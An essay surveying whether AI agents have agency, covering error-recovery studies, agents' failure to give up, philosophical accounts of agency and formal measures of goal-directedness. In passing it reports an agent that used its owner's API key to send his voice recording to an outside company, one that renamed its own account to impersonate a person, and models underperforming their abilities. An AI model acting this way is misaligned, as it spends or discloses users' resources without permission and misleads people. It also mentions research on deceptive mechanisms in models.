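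*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested small models on writing short programs. After a failure, a model got up to eight more attempts. In one version, it received only the original task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. A third version added the test results, and a fourth asked the model to diagnose the fault first.

| Model size | Task only | Failed program and notice | With test results | With diagnosis |
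|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they were given no information about their failure, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were too small to matter. Adding the test results to the bare notice of failure had no measurable effect. Remembering a failure could only help in the five-route calculation, but here it did harm, because a model that was shown its old program often wrote nearly the same one again. This happened in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when the old program was hidden.

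Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested general advice separately from information about the particular failure. A model with 7 billion weights wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They allowed five retries for each of 252 failures, always from the original scene. Fresh attempts without advice solved 68.3% of them. With advice from a lookup table, matched to the type of failure, such as a reminder to grasp the object before lifting it, retries solved 85.3%. The advantage remained when both methods had the same token budget.

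The controls weaken the case that this is informed repair. Advice meant for a different failure led to success in 86.1% of cases, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. The uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, so matching the advice to the failure may still have a small benefit. But most of the gain came from useful instructions that the model could have had from the start. Without these controls, the improvement over no advice would have looked like the robot learning from its mistakes.

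Stronger models probably do use such information. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), three of four models did at least as well when they repaired a program using error messages as when they made independent attempts, and they used fewer tokens. The exception was the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters. The repairs and the independent attempts also differed in how randomly the models chose their words, so the error messages may not fully explain the results. The AgentRewind tests, in which GPT-5.4 did far worse without notes on the abandoned attempt, are much better evidence that a failure can guide the next attempt. Confirming this for the best current models would still require the robot study's control, which here would mean replacing the notes with equally long notes from a different failure.

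### Obstacles unlike those in training

If training supplied only a list of routes, an agent should do badly when none of them works. Suppose a voice message arrives in an audio format invented last week, and a two-page description of the format is on the same machine. An agent that finds the description and writes a converter has used general skills from its training, but it can't have used a stored route. One that keeps passing the file to ffmpeg is relying on what usually works. The experimenter should also run the test without the description to check that it matters.

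Steinberger's report that a model used a C compiler to build a crude substitute for curl is closer to this than the voice message is, since people rarely need to do that. But examples of network programs in C are common, and the report is also a single anecdote.

Training agents to succeed at particular tasks may make them worse at coping with unfamiliar ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of a simulated environment agents discovered when they had no task. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks. An agent like this could recover from familiar errors very often and still be almost unable to recover from a new one.

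### Giving up

In Aristotle's account, a person who is deliberating stops when they reach an impossible step. A sensible person also stops when the goal is no longer worth the effort. The maze program in the example stops only when it finds the exit or runs out of passages, so an agent that weighs the goal against the effort required would be doing something that plain backtracking doesn't.

Current agents are poor at abandoning a search that isn't working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents quiz questions and a search tool that, in some runs, returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching until they had used up their eight actions. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, then answered only one of those questions on its own. When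 the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Telling the smaller models about the eight-action limit made them answer, but only on the last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Penalizing each search didn't help much either. The smaller models still waited for the deadline, and Haiku answered almost every question regardless of what it had found. Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 used the evidence to help decide when to stop.

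Agents also have trouble with tasks they should not carry out. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should complete one version and decline the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carry on when they lack a tool the task requires.

Persisting too long does not show that these systems lack agency, since people do it too. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and models in a game about filling fishing nets. The player chooses one kind of animal to collect, and the supply keeps changing, so switching is often better even though it means losing the catch so far. On a scale where 0 is ideal and higher values mean too much persistence,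 people averaged 3.17, GPT-5 4.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

Stopping at the right time does not prove much by itself either. Zhang and colleagues added a rule to the harness that forced the agent to answer after five useless results. This raised every model's success when the search tool was failing, but the ability to give up came from a few lines of ordinary code. A better experiment would keep the obstacle the same and change only the value of the goal or the effort the next attempt requires, without telling the agent when to stop. An agent that tried harder for a valuable goal and dropped a trivial one sooner, across many kinds of task, would be hard to describe as a program that merely tries the next available option. The sceptic could still call this search with a good estimate of whether another attempt is worthwhile,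 but would then have to explain how what a person does is different.

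## What counts as agency in a software system

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree widely about what agency requires. Their standards range from ones loose enough to make a thermostat an agent to ones so strict that some ordinary human behaviour doesn't qualify. Whether a person who deliberates does anything more than a searching program depends on the standard used.

### Fixed ends and varying means

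In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. A magnet pulls the filings straight towards it, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for as long as it stays there. Romeo heads straight for Juliet too, but he climbs a wall that blocks him or finds a way around it. He keeps the same end and can change his path to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to be in the way. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind.

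Physiologists of the time applied this test in an experiment that resembles a modern study of error recovery. They put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes argued that the frog must be acting for a purpose, because a mere machine wouldn't switch feet, just as pulling one trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the other barrel. James reported their argument without endorsing it. If a spinal cord doesn't have purposes, then switching once to a second method isn't enough for agency.

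In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. This definition doesn't refer to the mind. A clock has a use but isn't purposeful in this sense, because it doesn't move towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, and it works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to detect the remaining error and steering to reduce it.

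Feedback alone doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a device corrects its position at each step by $k$ times its current error $e_t$. The remaining error is then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

With $k = 0.5$ the error halves each time. With $k = 2.5$ every correction overshoots, and the device swings more and more widely around its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to the movements of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing further and further as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Software agents can also overcorrect, as when the agents in Li's experiments repeated a slow request and caused a duplicate, although the error would have disappeared if they had waited.

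By this standard, the agent in the voice-message case behaved purposefully, because it used the result of each command to choose the next. A fixed script that sends every recording to OpenAI would be more like a gun, which someone can use for a purpose but which doesn't correct its aim.

Rosenblueth and colleagues ignored what goes on inside machines and animals so they could analyse both in the same way. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car chasing a man to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. Many philosophers would want to know about the driver before deciding whether anyone had acted, even though this may make little difference to predicting the car's path.

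### Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires.

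Dennett's criterion does not include everything that behaves as if it had desires. A lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is, but Dennett excludes it because the supposed desire gives us no new predictions. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and invented the desire to match.

Dennett also denies that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict events, where the Martian can calculate the motion of every particle. They hear a woman on the telephone repeat that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, then ask the caller for a bottle of wine. The human immediately predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett argues that if the Martian never thinks in terms of beliefs and desires,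 it misses a pattern that is really there.

The voice message fits this account well. Steinberger remembered designing his relay to handle only text and images, so from the design stance he would have predicted no answer. Someone who assumed that the agent wanted to reply, and who knew what was on the machine, might have predicted that it would find a way to get text from the file. But that is easy to claim in hindsight, and one run falls far short of the voluminous prediction the account requires. Other runs fit badly. In one, an agent that needed to ask Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which no sensible set of beliefs and desires would have led us to expect. Dennett accepts that people are imperfectly rational too, so some failures are compatible with the intentional stance, though how many is partly a matter of judgement.

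### The thermostat objection

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off to reduce the difference. It uses feedback, and we can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Critics object that if this is enough for agency, saying that an AI agent has agency tells us almost nothing.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs, though it has no concept of heat. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Engineers could give it a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do without changes, and give more reason to say that its internal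 states are about this room and its temperature. Dennett sees no point along the way at which real belief suddenly begins, and he treats the enormous difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree.

James's criterion is stricter. A simple thermostat keeps closing its switch even if someone disconnects the boiler, much as the filings keep pressing against the card. It has an end of sorts but only one means of reaching it, so it fails the test.

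In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets out what he calls the unity condition. Many different sensations lead an animal to seek food, and it does so in many ways. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, but in all of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. When one simple mechanism explains all the behaviour, as with a thermostat, describing it in terms of wants adds nothing to the explanation.

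An AI agent can still pass this test even if a single formula describes how it chooses every action. The formula covers its useless loops as well as its recoveries, so it doesn't identify what the recoveries have in common. But to apply the test, we would need many runs in which the agent reached the same end by different routes, and the voice message case is only one run.

### Definitions from computing

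Computer scientists needed a definition for a more practical reason, which was to distinguish agents from other programs. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
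- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

In the stronger sense, the system's designers must also describe or build it using concepts we normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief and intention. A programmer can name a variable "belief" without giving the program anything like a belief, so meeting this definition doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the system has such mental states.

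Wooldridge and Jennings also discuss the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which we could treat as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it's useless because we understand the mechanism and can describe it more simply. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

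A weakness of this conclusion is that a system might stop being an agent once engineers understood it better. But Wooldridge and Jennings point out that even a complete technical description can be impractical for explaining a complex system's behavior. For example, listing what every circuit does is not a practical way to explain why a menu opens. Language models are an extreme case, since their developers have every weight but still can't use the weights to explain why a model chose curl.

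Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The definition does not refer to beliefs. A payroll program does not qualify because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A spell checker run on a finished letter typically does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that watches and corrects while the person types might. Franklin and Graesser also count a thermostat as an agent, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes of any definition.

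Under this definition, the same language model can be part of an agent in one system and not in another. A program that calls the model once to summarise a report resembles the payroll program, whereas a system counts as an agent if its harness lets the model run commands and read the results until a job is done. The definition therefore applies most naturally to the model and harness together.

Companies still define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that transcribed recordings and answered them could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because the programmer would have chosen all the steps.

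### Action for reasons

In philosophy, agency usually means the capacity for intentional action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the modern version of this view comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. The reason takes the form of a short piece of practical reasoning, in which one premise gives the goal, such as answering the question in a recording, and another gives a way to reach it, such as transcribing the recording.

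The same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. A person who intentionally turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to, but alerting the burglar is still something they did. If the voice-message agent acted at all in this sense, it may have intentionally obtained a transcript without intentionally spending its owner's money or disclosing his voice to a company, although one upload did all three.

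Davidson added that beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way, as well as make sense of it. The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. Suppose an agent has the goal of deleting a file and writes a plan so long that it fills the disk. This triggers an unrelated cleanup program, which deletes the file. The goal caused the deletion, but the agent didn't delete the file intentionally. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general what counts as the right way.

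Most supporters of this theory are realists about mental states, so they would not accept successful prediction as sufficient, as Dennett does. They want to know whether the system contains states that represent its goal and its situation, and whether it combines them in reasoning. Davidson himself thought such states required linguistic competence, and so attributed them only to humans. That requirement does not easily exclude a language model, which is at least outwardly fluent, though fluency alone might not have satisfied him.

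A model's own explanation is poor evidence that such states caused its behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows this with a guessing game. A person asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Random sampling is off, so the model is in the same state each time the game is repeated. The person then turns sampling on and asks for the number, and the answers can differ. Since the runs were identical up to that question, the model can't have chosen a different number in each one beforehand.

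A model can generate reasons for its actions afterwards in the same way. Reasoning recorded before each command would be better evidence, although it still might not be what led to the command.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Harry Frankfurt thought this theory left out how an agent guides an action while carrying it out. Several defenders have answered that the theory can explain guidance. Error recovery is relevant to this dispute because an agent that notices a failed conversion and changes its next command shows at least the outward form of such guidance, while a script that simply runs from start to finish does not.

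Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI disagree about how much of agency AI systems lack. Patrick Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons in some sense. Extending this to a language model whose weights no longer change while it works requires a further argument. Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can interact, adapt and act on its own without understanding anything. He and a follower of Davidson could agree on everything the voice-message agent did and still disagree about whether it was an agent.

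### Endorsing a desire and keeping to a plan

Frankfurt is best known for his account of what makes an agent also a person. People have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt says that people identify with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them to act.

An AI agent could write that it wishes it didn't want to finish a task, but the sentence alone wouldn't show that it had either desire. Evidence that it endorsed or rejected a desire would have to include some effect on its behaviour, such as working to weaken a tendency it had described as unwelcome. The voice-message case contains no such evidence.

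The philosopher David Velleman drew a more radical lesson from Frankfurt. Because people can disown any desire that moves them, being moved by desires isn't enough for a person to take part in an action. Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent because it doesn't deliberate or decide. Someone who acts on an unwelcome desire still takes part in the action, though in a defective way. This exchange is useful when critics of AI agency ask which component of the software is supposed to be the agent. For people, Mele's answer is the whole human being, and a defender of AI agency could similarly point to the whole system.

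Michael Bratman emphasises planning. He argues that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires, because they organise what people do over long periods. Someone who has decided to spend June writing a book turns down a trip that month without reconsidering the decision. Bratman also describes self-governing policies, which settle what a person will treat as a reason. A person with a policy of never reading other people's letters doesn't count curiosity as a reason to open one. Because such policies persist and connect a person's actions over time, he thinks they can represent the person's own standpoint.

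The voice message took about ten seconds to answer, which is far too short to test this. A task of many hours would be more informative, especially if the agent met a tempting shortcut that conflicted with its plan. It would also matter whether the plan survived when the harness shortened the context. The agent could preserve the plan by storing it in a file and rereading it. But obeying a rule in a file isn't yet a policy in Bratman's sense, because the agent must also be able to re-examine and revise it.

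### Systems that maintain themselves

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), base a demanding account of agency on simple living systems rather than human thought. They require that a system define its own individuality, be a source of activity in its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. They combine these conditions to define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

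Individuality is the hardest condition for software to meet. A cell produces and maintains its own boundary, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because we find that grouping useful. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots usually count as individuals only because their parts are bolted together or because they do something their designers find useful. With a language model agent, even the parts are hard to identify. The weights may be in a distant data centre, serving thousands of people, while the harness and files are on a user's laptop. Whether the "agent" is the weights, the program or a particular run depends on what we want to know.

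An agent can be a source of activity without supplying the energy for its actions. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider requiring it to supply that energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny movements. Similarly, an AI agent gets its electricity from elsewhere, which shouldn't count against it. It also needs a message from someone to start, but then it produces a long series of actions that nobody dictated.

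The requirement about norms is harder for software to meet. A bacterium that swims away from food may starve, so it can do badly by a standard that comes from its own organisation. If the voice-message agent had answered wrongly, Steinberger might have chosen a worse restaurant, but the agent's continued existence did not depend on the answer.

By these conditions, a primitive cell that pumps ions through its membrane can qualify as an agent while a program that repairs software for a day does not, which reverses the usual ranking. Barandiaran and Lola Almendros later concluded that ChatGPT wasn't an autonomous agent by the same conditions. However, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this approach, unlike the one based on intentions, can allow for autonomous agents that combine humans and machines.

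A critic could question why self-maintenance should matter so much, since people who die to save someone else are clearly acting, even though their action ends their lives. A defender can answer that they could form that purpose only because they were already living, self-maintaining beings. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces such a development from protocells to human autonomy. That may explain where human agency came from, but it doesn't prove that agency can't arise in any other way.

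### Agency as several dimensions

Since systems can have some of these features without others, some researchers no longer treat agency as a yes-or-no question. Lassiter and Bent organise existing tests under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A thermostat would score very low on learning and a chatbot without tools would score low on interaction, with no need to decide which is the "real" agent.

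The scores can still hide disagreements between evaluators. One measure in Lassiter and Bent's collection gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. In the voice-message case, sending the recording to OpenAI could earn 1 or −1, depending on whether the evaluator thinks the agent was allowed to use the key.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes three dimensions of agency for regulators to measure and limit. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for help. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, including by changing its approach when the first one fails, so this definition of agency includes some error recovery.

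They also propose a way to adjust each dimension inside the model. Researchers would train a small program, called a probe, to find a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, persistence. While the model runs, a controller would change the activity $h$ at selected layers by

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

choosing $\alpha$ so that a second probe's reading reached a chosen target between −1 and 1. An operator could then turn persistence down like the volume on a radio. This is only a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph have not tested it on agents. The probes might respond to text about persistence without having found whatever makes the model persist.

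Boddy and Joseph want to measure agency separately from intelligence, which is sensible because intelligence and initiative don't always go together. But goal persistence, as they define it, is difficult to separate from intelligence. A weak model may stop because it can't find a second approach, and would then score low for lack of skill. One remedy would be to measure persistence only on obstacles that the model has overcome when told to keep trying.

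Dimensions describe a system better than a single label does, but the older dispute remains because people still have to decide which dimensions belong to agency. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably add self-maintenance, and every current software agent would score close to zero on it.

### The voice message under each account

The table assumes that Steinberger's account of the steps is accurate.

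| Account | What it requires | What the case shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | A fixed end and a choice of means | A route that nobody had laid out | Whether the agent would have found others |
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Behaviour directed at a goal, usually corrected by feedback | Each result influenced the next command | Whether it would have noticed a bad transcript |
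| Dennett | Many reliable predictions from beliefs and desires | One result that fits them | How often such predictions succeed |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Autonomy, communication, reactivity and initiative | All four, with initiative only in choosing means | Whether it would start anything unprompted |
| Franklin and Graesser | Sensing and acting over time for an agenda | The model and harness together qualify | Very little |
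| Anscombe and Davidson | Action for a reason; for Davidson, one that also causes it | Steps that make sense as means to an answer | Whether the agent had such reasons and acted on them |
| Frankfurt, on persons | Endorsement of one's own desires | Nothing relevant | Whether it has any attitude to its goals |
| Bratman, on self-governance | Plans and policies that hold over time | A few connected steps | Whether it would keep to a plan for hours |
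| Barandiaran and colleagues | A self-maintaining individual with its own norms | Activity, but no self-maintenance | Little, since the agent does not qualify |
| Boddy and Joseph | Degrees of rigidity, independence and persistence | High independence and some persistence | Rigidity, which only shows across many tasks |

More runs of the same kind would help show agency under James's and Dennett's accounts, especially if an experimenter blocked different routes each time. For Davidson's account, researchers would also need evidence about what goes on inside the model. No number of successful recoveries would show agency under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because succeeding at the task does not help maintain the agent itself.

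### Whether agency requires consciousness

None of these accounts lists consciousness as a separate requirement. Rosenblueth and colleagues apply theirs to torpedoes, Franklin and Graesser to thermostats, and Barandiaran and colleagues to very simple cells. Dennett's test depends on predicting behaviour, and the dimensional accounts also leave out experience.

James comes closest to linking flexible behaviour with consciousness, because he offers his criterion as a sign of mind and notes that psychologists used the same test to judge how much consciousness there is in the nerve centres of reptiles. They took flexible behaviour as evidence of consciousness, without requiring independent proof.

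Accounts of agency based on reasons, endorsement or plans could require consciousness indirectly. Davidson's theory explains action by beliefs and desires, so if only conscious beings can have those, only conscious beings can act. Frankfurt's account says that a person cares about their own motives, and some would say that caring requires feeling. But a philosopher can accept these theories of action without accepting the further claims about belief and caring, and so can consistently call an AI system an agent while denying that it is conscious.

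### Goals that come from someone else

A common objection to calling software an agent is that its goals come from someone else. Steinberger, not the program, wanted to know about a restaurant, so on this view he was the agent and the software was his instrument, however cleverly it worked. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes the traditional contrast between artefacts, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, which appear to have purposes of their own.

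Franklin and Graesser point out that "agent" commonly means either one who acts or one who acts in someone else's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Anyone who acts for somebody else is still acting, so a system can be an agent in the first sense even if someone else gave it its goal.

A person can show agency while pursuing a goal that someone else set. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to find a restaurant that is open late and takes large groups. The website is down, so the assistant telephones a hotel and gets a recommendation from the concierge. The manager supplied the goal, but the assistant decided to telephone the hotel, and we would hold the assistant responsible for that decision. If the assistant had instead read a colleague's private messages to find a restaurant, the manager's request would not excuse it. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, use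 a similar comparison, describing agents in the weak sense as assistants that can take limited initiative, as a human secretary would.

Some instructions leave no choice of strategy. Shkolnikov's example is a person who reads out a misleading script on someone else's orders. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Shkolnikov applies this to language models, which can reproduce strategies from their prompt or training data, and argues that even clear evidence of a deceptive mechanism wouldn't show that the model originated the deception. His definition of deceit still allows the objective to come from outside. Where a goal came from and how a system pursues it need separate evidence.

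The voice-message agent falls between the script reader and the assistant. Steinberger gave it its main goal, but as far as we know, nobody told it to identify the format, convert the file or look for a key. It set those smaller goals itself. If its training data contained a similar chain of steps, though, it was closer to the script reader than it seems.

The comparison with an employee is imperfect because an employee takes the job for reasons of their own, such as the salary, and can resign if the work becomes objectionable. Software agents sometimes refuse a task, but their readiness to accept or refuse also comes from training. A defender of software agency can reply that people didn't choose their basic drives either. Those came from evolution and upbringing, and we still say that people act. If an outside origin were enough to disqualify a goal, it would disqualify nearly all human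 goals.

People can reject an inherited goal, such as an ambition their parents gave them, or make it their own and organise decades of their life around it, and this ability may still make a difference. It matters a great deal on Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts, where the borrowed-goal objection is much stronger. The objection is also strong on Barandiaran and colleagues' account, since an organism's drives help to keep it going, wherever they came from. Davidson's theory does not require a desire to be original. On this theory, if the agent represented Steinberger's question as something to answer, and that representation caused its commands in the right way, it acted for a reason, even though the reason began with him.

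## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Researchers can test whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal, wherever the goal came from. The main formal measures build on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. On these measures, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal predicts its behaviour better than not assuming one. The result depends heavily on which alternative prediction is used for comparison. Assuming a goal may predict behaviour far better than random guessing but worse than a simple rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead".

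### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule links what it senses to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal and mostly chooses actions that serve it. They give each hypothesis a starting probability of one half and update by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

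Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is their probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over all the rules. There are usually far more possible rules than goals, so each rule starts with a tiny share of the probability and has to predict the actions very well to make up for it.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the square in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report:

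| What the triangle did | Favoured hypothesis | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent, if goals may change | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
| Ran in circles | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
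| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The triangle that turned at walls got past every obstacle but was still classified as a device, because the turning rule predicted its moves much better than assuming that any balloon was its goal. The triangle that took 66 steps wasted 30 of them and was classified as an agent. So getting past obstacles wasn't enough to be classified as an agent on this test, and efficiency wasn't required. The last row also shows that a triangle can be classified as a device by default, since neither hypothesis predicted the random moves well.

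A system doesn't have to plan to count as an agent under this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot about its behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

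The probability this method produces is subjective, since it depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely each seems beforehand. The method is also hard to scale up. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that it was tested only in small grid worlds, and nobody could list the rules that a language model at a command line might be following.

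### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the alternative. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, they model a mouse that wants cheese as moving towards it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

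where $\beta$ represents how reliably it pursues the goal. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and a mouse that goes towards the cheese 90% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 1.1. This formula comes from a general principle, which is to assume that behaviour is as random as it can be for a given level of success. They choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the actual behaviour and measure how much better it does than a coin toss. With two options, the score in bits per decision is

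$$G = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| How often the agent takes the option that serves the goal | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The score measures evidence, which adds up across independent decisions. Twenty such decisions at 90% give 10.6 bits, or odds of roughly 1,600 to 1 that the agent was not choosing at random.

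An agent that takes the goal-serving option only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because consistently avoiding something is as predictable as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance would fix this. The score also falls when a goal is easier to reach, which makes sense because success at something easy is weaker evidence of trying. In another grid world, they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, and the score of the best possible behaviour went down.

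Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness if its supposed goal is to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against treating the text a language model writes as the goal when measuring its goal-directedness. The goal should concern some effect in the world, such as whether the cheese gets eaten.

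Comparing behaviour with random choice is a weak test of whether error recovery is directed at a goal. Almost no random string of characters does anything useful at a command line, so any program that regularly gets a recording transcribed would score extremely high. A fixed script that uploads every recording to the same service would score as well as an agent that worked out the route for itself, if both always succeeded. To distinguish the script from the agent, we need to compare their behaviour with what rules would produce, as in Orseau and colleagues' method.

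### Doing as well as one can

Both measures can confuse a lack of direction with a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ the result of random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is two thirds. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best.

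The researchers tested eight models on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks, but each measurement of a block's height was off by a random amount, typically around 10%. It could repeat measurements any number of times. To test how accurately it could measure, the researchers separately asked it for the height of a single block. They then simulated how it would do if it chose its two blocks with that accuracy. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and some of these tasks also required it to build the towers.

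Most of the models performed below their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

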